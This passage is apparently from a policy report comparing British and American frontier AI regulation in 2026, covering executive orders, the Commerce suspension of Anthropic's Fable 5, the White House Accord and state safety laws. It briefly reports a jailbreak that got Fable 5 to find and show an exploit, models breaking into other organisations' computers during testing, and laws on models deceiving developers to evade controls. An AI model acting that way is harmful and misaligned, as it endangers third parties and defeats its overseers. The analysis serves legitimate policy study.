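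More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban of this kind, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. But private members' bills rarely become law, and Sobel's had no government support as it approached its second reading, due on 13 November. Peers also tried to amend a cyber security bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the government rejected this "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

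The most detailed plan is the Commons business committee's *Guardrails for growth*. The ten gaps it identifies partly overlap with what companies had already promised in Seoul.

| Gap in British safeguards | Closest promise in the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Companies explain how outsiders take part, if they do |
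| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | Companies consider outside evaluations where appropriate |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Companies assess risks during development and invest in security |
| No mandatory, independently checked assessment before a high-risk release | Companies assess risks before release |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Companies work towards sharing information |
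| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development or release | Companies stop if they cannot stay below their own thresholds |
| Too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse | None specific to such models |
| Inadequate liability and routes to redress | None |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | None |

Where the two lists overlap, the company decides whether it has done enough. The committee would give that decision to a regulator with powers to demand independent verification, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and AISI would supply the evidence. Companies may speak more freely to AISI's scientists if a separate body issues the fines, an advantage the committee may not have intended.

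The committee also makes an economic case. It calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it thinks checking other people's AI systems could become an export industry. The £400 billion figure is based on OECD estimates of productivity growth and does little to show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

### Sector by sector, or duties for developers?

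The government prefers to regulate AI by sector because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A medical regulator understands the risks of a diagnostic tool better than a general AI regulator would. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament as AI minister that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. Ministers also say that this approach leaves room for innovation and that voluntary cooperation already gets results. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported Narayan as saying that no country outside the United States sees as many of the West's frontier models as Britain does, and that he would consider legislation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

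This view once had influential support in Parliament. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (May 2024) that the sectoral approach was right.

Critics answer that a frontier model can do harm before any sector uses it. In the incidents of summer 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them, when no hospital inspector or financial regulator had reason to be watching. Developers can also stop cooperating. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that AISI once again had early access to major American models, but the companies could withdraw it again. Narayan's condition for legislating is also a weak safeguard, because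 he has not said what would count as failure. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said his October measures put "no obligation on AI developers".

The government's best reply is that a British law would have limited reach. Most frontier developers are abroad, and some might withhold their models from Britain rather than accept a ban or a costly approval process. This is a serious argument against Britain acting alone on shutdowns and prohibitions. It is much weaker against mandatory incident reports or a right of access for AISI. These would give the government useful information even if no other country did the same, and would cost a large developer little.

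The two sides may also be closer than they sound. Narayan said "most" AI systems, and in 2024 his party promised duties for the makers of the most powerful models while leaving the rest to sector regulators. A narrow law on frontier developers would fit that policy. The human rights committee wants a much broader bill, covering the whole supply chain, but an unwillingness to go that far does not explain why the narrow bill has not appeared.

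### Britain's absence in September and its plans for the G20

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a non-binding joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain thresholds.

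Britain did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China and France did not sign either, but Britain's absence stood out because it had started the summit series. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent".

The next day Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, and presented the country as an "honest broker". The most generous explanation for Britain's absence is probably that a broker may prefer not to join one camp before the talks begin, especially a camp without Washington or Beijing. A less generous one is that the statement calls for mandatory testing, which Britain does not require at home.

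The same thing happened on 9 November, when Burnham joined a call on AI that Macron chaired. According to *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Burnham thanked Macron for advancing international cooperation and offered AISI's expertise. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the French declaration that day without Britain, although the text remains open to others.

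Britain has dealt with some of the signatories separately. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada that covers common standards, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). On 12 November it agreed with Norway to explore closer work between the two countries' testing bodies, as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Britain is evidently willing to cooperate with these countries on the technical work, but it has been more reluctant to sign their demands.

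For the G20, Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Commons committee asked ministers to publish negotiating priorities and milestones within three months, by mid-February, and to assess the options for a treaty. It also insisted that seeking international agreement should not delay domestic safeguards.

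The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. That also makes agreement difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists among the obstacles American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable before a leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. A text that both countries could sign might well be weaker than the one Britain declined to sign in September.

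Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups settled principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The comparison exposes a weakness in his plan, because governments in 2008 already had bank regulators with legal powers to apply what their leaders agreed. Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI, so even a successful Manchester Compact would depend on the kind of domestic law that the government has put off to negotiate the compact.

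## What has American executive action achieved?

American presidents have had no frontier safety statute to apply either. But they direct agencies with broad older powers, and nearly all the leading developers are American companies subject to them. In 2023 Joe Biden used one of these powers to make developers report to the government. In June 2026 Donald Trump's officials used another, and two of the world's most capable models went offline the same evening.

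### What an executive order can compel

An executive order can only tell federal agencies to do what the Constitution or an existing statute allows. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills by order, even in wartime. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not approved or to cancel a state law. Trump's Order 14365 of December 2025, which sought to pre-empt state AI laws, therefore had to direct agencies to oppose them by other means.

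An executive order affects companies indirectly. If a statute already lets an agency demand information or require licences, the president can tell the agency to use that power on AI developers, and a developer that refuses faces the statute's penalties. Otherwise, the president can only ask developers to cooperate.

The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Its requirements last longer if an agency turns them into a formal regulation, because the agency must then usually publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before repealing the regulation. Writing a regulation takes just as long as repealing one, and Biden's officials ran out of time.

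### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Wilful refusal to provide this information can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison would presumably matter to its executives.

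Any company that was training or planning to train a model above the order's threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its training plans and the security around them
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response

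Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were.

The threshold for models was $10^{26}$ operations of training compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequences it was a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. The threshold for clusters was $10^{20}$ operations per second, which fits the main threshold well:

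$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

A cluster at the threshold would need about 12 days at full speed to train a covered model, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Even if a developer failed to report, the government would have known of most places where anyone could train such a model quickly.

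This was a modest duty. The order required developers to report the results of tests but did not say that they had to run any, although Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the duty as "testing and reporting requirements". The order also gave no one the power to stop a release.

Commerce began using the power within Biden's 90-day deadline, according to the White House, and ran a pilot survey of companies. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized it. By outside estimates, no publicly released model had crossed $10^{26}$ operations when Biden left office, although companies were planning some that would. So the duty produced some confidential reports on future models, but ended at about the time it would have begun to cover released ones.

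Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce's AI safety institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to their new models before and after release. Trump's officials kept the institute and renegotiated the agreements. These voluntary agreements outlasted the binding order, probably because they required only what the companies had accepted.

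### From revocation to the Action Plan

Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended more than 90 actions, mostly on faster innovation, data centres and exports. Safety was a small part of it. The plan backed research into how models work and how to control them, and it put the institute, by then called CAISI, in charge of assessing national security risks, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes. None of this imposed duties on developers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, he complained about regulation "used under the guise of national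 security". A year later, he cited national security when he signed the most drastic restriction that any of the three jurisdictions has placed on a frontier model.

### Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials had been considering pre-release checks on models since at least the spring, and an early draft order would have made them mandatory. A draft in May would have given the government access to each model for up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the period at 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

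Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, which the government published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), sets out a process that works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, consults other officials and decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
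3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Officials may see a model earlier than the phrase "30-day review" suggests, because the 30 days come before the release to partners, which comes before general release. The developer can decline at every stage. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

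| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than $10^{26}$ operations in training | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Who can tell in advance | The developer, by arithmetic | The NSA |
| What the developer does | Must report plans, security and test results | May hand over the model for up to 30 days |
| Main risks in view | Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control | Cyber attacks |
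| Penalty for refusing | A fine or prison, under the Defense Production Act | None under the order |

Trump's order is weaker in law, but it offers officials access to the model itself, whereas Biden's reporting duty gave them only the company's account of it. Testing capability also avoids the main flaw of a compute threshold. There are sensible reasons to classify the benchmark, since a developer could otherwise train its model to the test and an attacker could learn what the NSA thinks possible. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies alike, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the order on this point.

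The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse it was supposed to form to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. The report also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

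By December the government had put some of this in place, though the public could see little of it. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It still had not published the document on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

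Reviews started before the framework existed. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models in June, when the White House pressed Meta to do the same. The secrecy is therefore weak evidence that nothing was happening, but it prevents outsiders from knowing how many models the NSA has designated or whether a review has led to changes in any model.

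### How Commerce took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. They share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

The company's two statements and the government's letters, parts of which journalists have quoted, give this sequence:

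| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A letter from Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign national can have access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Lutnick twelve questions |
| 23 June | A legal technology company sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
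| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The letter covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching both models off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

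The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's side as described by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. By his account, the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

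Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Other researchers could check this claim if they had the Amazon report, but it comes from the company with the most to lose.

The government's best argument is about the underlying model, regardless of what the jailbreak found. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. An official who saw one hole in the filters three days after release could reasonably worry that there were more. It is harder to say whether that justified a worldwide shutdown, because Commerce has not published its assessment.

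Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's "own independent assessments" of risk. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for such a capable model, but no public document reconciles them.

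Lutnick's letter of 26 June gave a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change both the list and the licence requirements. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a shared industry standard.

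### A trade law as a safety law

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and anyone who receives a model's weights has clearly received the technology. But Fable customers send questions over the internet and get answers without seeing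 the weights, and the same regulations have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

Commerce could answer that a rival can send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the replies, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. The Harvard essay argues that this answer is legally doubtful, because the rules on foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer that too. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the first lawsuit, so the courts may never settle the question.

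Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the letter. The letter did not formally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

The episode is strong evidence that the United States has leverage over developers without a safety statute. Anthropic stood to lose its foreign customers and face prosecution, and it could hardly doubt that the government would notice, so both the loss and the chance of punishment in Bach and Newman's formula were high. It complied within hours but said publicly that the government was wrong. OpenAI also agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners after officials asked, though it said such reviews were not sustainable. Neither DW nor Axios mentions a licence order in describing these requests. Kessler told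 Congress that other developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already called the order voluntary only "in form".

This leverage is limited, though. Export controls govern who receives a technology, so they do little about a model that escapes its developer's control during testing. A company that could verify its users' nationality might keep serving Americans while the controls were in force. The rules also exempt software that its maker has already published widely, so they are weakest against models whose weights anyone can download. And if Kimi K2.7 really can find the same vulnerabilities, Commerce withdrew the American product but left a Chinese substitute available.

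The suspension led to one documented safety repair, a better record than most instruments in this field have. How much the repair improved safety depends on whether the flaw was serious. But for more than two weeks, defenders lost access to models they had been using to find and fix weaknesses. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. That seems right about the defenders, but 18 days is too short to show much about market share.

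### The White House Accord, the Force and the talks with China

After the agent incidents of the summer, Trump chose an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company promises to:

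- put controls in place to monitor what its models can do
- create an internal team to run those controls
- work with independent outside auditors
- form an independent committee to oversee the team

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A company that falsely told its customers it complied might face a deceptive advertising case, but that would punish only the false claim, not the missing controls.

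The accord goes further than the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024, which only required them to consider outside evaluation. But the company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditing has the same conflict, and American law deals with it by imposing duties on auditors and having a public body inspect their work. AI auditors have no such duties or inspections, and there is no agreed standard for them to audit against.

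Implementation was still at an early stage in December. Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December they would have the internal team and the external auditor in place and announce how they would monitor models for unexpected access to outside computer systems, which is what went wrong in the summer. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders can fairly easily check whether the companies meet at least the first of these deadlines, which would make the accord more testable than its wording suggests.

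In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States' lead in the technology, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). This mandate is more about competition than safety. The Force could still help, since the June order alone divided its work among the Treasury, the NSA, Commerce, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and Bach and Newman count a single clear authority as part of regulatory capacity. But it cannot sanction a developer unless one of those agencies already can.

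Trump has also opened a channel to China. After he met President Xi Jinping in September, American officials announced a line for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing described the latter simply as an AI dialogue in its statement. iDNES.cz reported that the two leaders agreed safety measures were necessary. Biden's officials had held a round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and he and Xi later agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the talks did not become a regular series. The new channel is so far only an agreement to talk, but it could matter a good deal in an emergency because neither government can inspect the other's laboratories.

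### Speed and its price

The main argument for relying on presidents and their officials is that they can act quickly. Commerce acted three days after the release of Fable 5, while the EU took more than five years from its first proposal in 2021 to get enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models. Models change faster than legislatures work, and officials with discretion can respond to risks nobody foresaw when the law was written. They can also stop quickly when they have made a mistake, whereas a statute that banned the wrong thing might stay in force for years. Kessler took this view in July, telling Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

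Critics reply that nobody can plan around a power like this. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), which two Democrats and two Republicans signed, asks twelve questions, most of which a statute would have answered beforehand. They include what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back, and who would decide. Kessler confirmed that Commerce's letter had not gone through the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application receives. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects that the government had no proportionate remedy between closed-door pressure and an emergency shutdown.

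Executive action also risks favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain earlier in the year, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the letter was a punishment, because the security concern may have been sincere. But even a justified decision looks suspect without published criteria, which would have let Commerce show that its concern was sincere.

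Discretion can also lose American suppliers their customers abroad. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. A European hospital or bank that lost its security tools overnight has a reason to switch, whatever it thinks of American safety policy.

The argument for speed is mostly an objection to how slowly legislatures act. Congress could pass a law that lets officials suspend a model at once, provided they give reasons within days, apply the same test to every developer and face a court afterwards. Such a law would keep most of the speed, and a later president could not revoke it alone. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process of this sort. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and fair.

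Until then, the threat of another letter gives companies a reason to join the voluntary reviews, as Kessler intended, but also a reason to keep quiet about flaws. If a company shows officials a weakness in its model, they may use it as grounds for a shutdown.

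## Do the laws of American states count towards the United States' position?

American developers also have some safety duties that no president can revoke, because state legislatures imposed them. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and some of Illinois's begin in January 2027. Federal statutes contain almost no binding rules for frontier models, so the United States' score on binding force depends on whether state laws count.

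Choosing which level of government to count makes little difference for Britain or the EU. Britain has no frontier safety law at any level, and the EU made its rules centrally for all 27 member states. The United States is the only one of the three where the two levels of government take opposing approaches.

California also claims to lead in its own right. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, his office called the state a "world leader in safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

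### What the three frontier laws require

SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It followed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on suppliers of computing power as well as developers, and required a way to shut models down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared six state bills and found that the most burdensome proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

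Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

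All three laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold that Joe Biden used. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the line by splitting the work into stages. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Google DeepMind therefore qualifies through its parent company. A large developer must:

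1. write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects the model's weights and manages its own internal use of the model
2. review the framework every year, and publish any important change with its reasons within 30 days
3. publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators
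4. send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
5. report critical safety incidents
6. avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

A risk is "catastrophic" if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

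The main differences between the laws are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
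| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The main advance on the promises companies made in Seoul is that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework. The developer still chooses its own thresholds, though, and can loosen them if it publishes its reasons. None of the three laws gives officials the power to examine a model or block its release.

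The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model only if someone dies or is injured. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York and Illinois use the same wording. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside all of these categories.

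The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. For the larger developer, the EU's maximum of 3% would come to $600 million. Several violations could add up to more, but a developer still risks little. Most large developers will probably comply anyway, because complying requires little change. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The law is therefore likely to have more effect on a developer that would otherwise publish nothing or might quietly stop publishing.

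Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about a new model. But the main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers, so many of the smaller developers' duties are less binding than they look. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no penalty under those clauses.

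The laws of California, Illinois and New York differ. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangers or violations, which New York's act does not. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so New York's rules could grow without another vote of the legislature. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of supervising them.

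### Who audits the developers?

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Lawmakers in California and New York had considered a similar requirement but dropped it, in New York after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets much more specific rules for audits than the White House accord. The developer hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, so neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary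 and a redacted version.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. This is a weakness, because an auditor could find that a company had followed a lax framework perfectly. The act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards are specific to frontier AI.

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on assessing AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme under which independent verification organisations can assess AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January and requires these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state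 register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, so for now they add little to California's binding rules. They could matter more outside the state, because Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028, and so will the companies that signed the White House accord, if they take it seriously.

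### Washington's attempts to override the states

Donald Trump's administration wants to replace state laws with light national rules. It argues mainly that differing state laws raise costs for American companies competing with China. A president cannot cancel state laws, so the administration needs Congress to pre-empt them or a court to strike them down for conflicting with federal law or the Constitution.

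In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump acted against state AI laws by executive order instead. CSIS describes two of the main tools in Order 14365, a task force to challenge these laws in court and possible limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the government considers "onerous". The AI Action Plan had already recommended the funding limits in July.

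The task force will find it difficult to challenge state laws on frontier safety, because Congress has passed no frontier safety statute and so there is little federal law for SB 53 to contradict. An argument that California is regulating the whole country's commerce may fail, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. The government might do better to argue that the publication duties force companies to speak, since the First Amendment limits such duties. The privacy group EPIC contends that the proposed agency statement cannot override state laws either.

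The order also failed to deter the three states that had gone furthest, though its threat may have discouraged others. Within nine months, Hochul had signed New York's amended act, Governor JB Pritzker had signed Illinois's and Newsom had signed California's two auditing laws.

In a legislative framework from March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national law that would pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws, including future ones. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would put pre-emption into statute, which would be far more effective than an executive order. Neither the framework nor the draft has legal force.

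The November elections have made it harder for the White House to remove state duties without putting federal ones in their place, because few of the Democrats who will control Congress from January are likely to vote for that. The outgoing Congress could still attach pre-emption to another bill in its last weeks. After that, the argument will probably be about whether a federal law sets a floor, which would let states keep stricter rules such as Illinois's audits, or a ceiling, which would end those audits unless the federal law also required them. The rewritten FRONTIER Act would set a floor, but the bill's Republican co-sponsor had not backed the new version by November, and Trump could veto it. The state laws will most likely stay in force for the next year or so because Washington cannot agree on a replacement.

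### Is there really a patchwork?

Lawyers disagree about whether state laws count towards the United States' position. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three frontier statutes "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national compliance standard.

The second description fits the texts of the frontier safety laws better. The three laws share their thresholds and their definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and a company can satisfy the reporting rules in all of them by meeting the 72-hour deadline. "Patchwork" better describes the hundreds of state bills on other AI subjects. Frontier safety law could also become a patchwork if more states add their own duties, as Illinois did with audits. Michigan and Massachusetts have bills under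 discussion.

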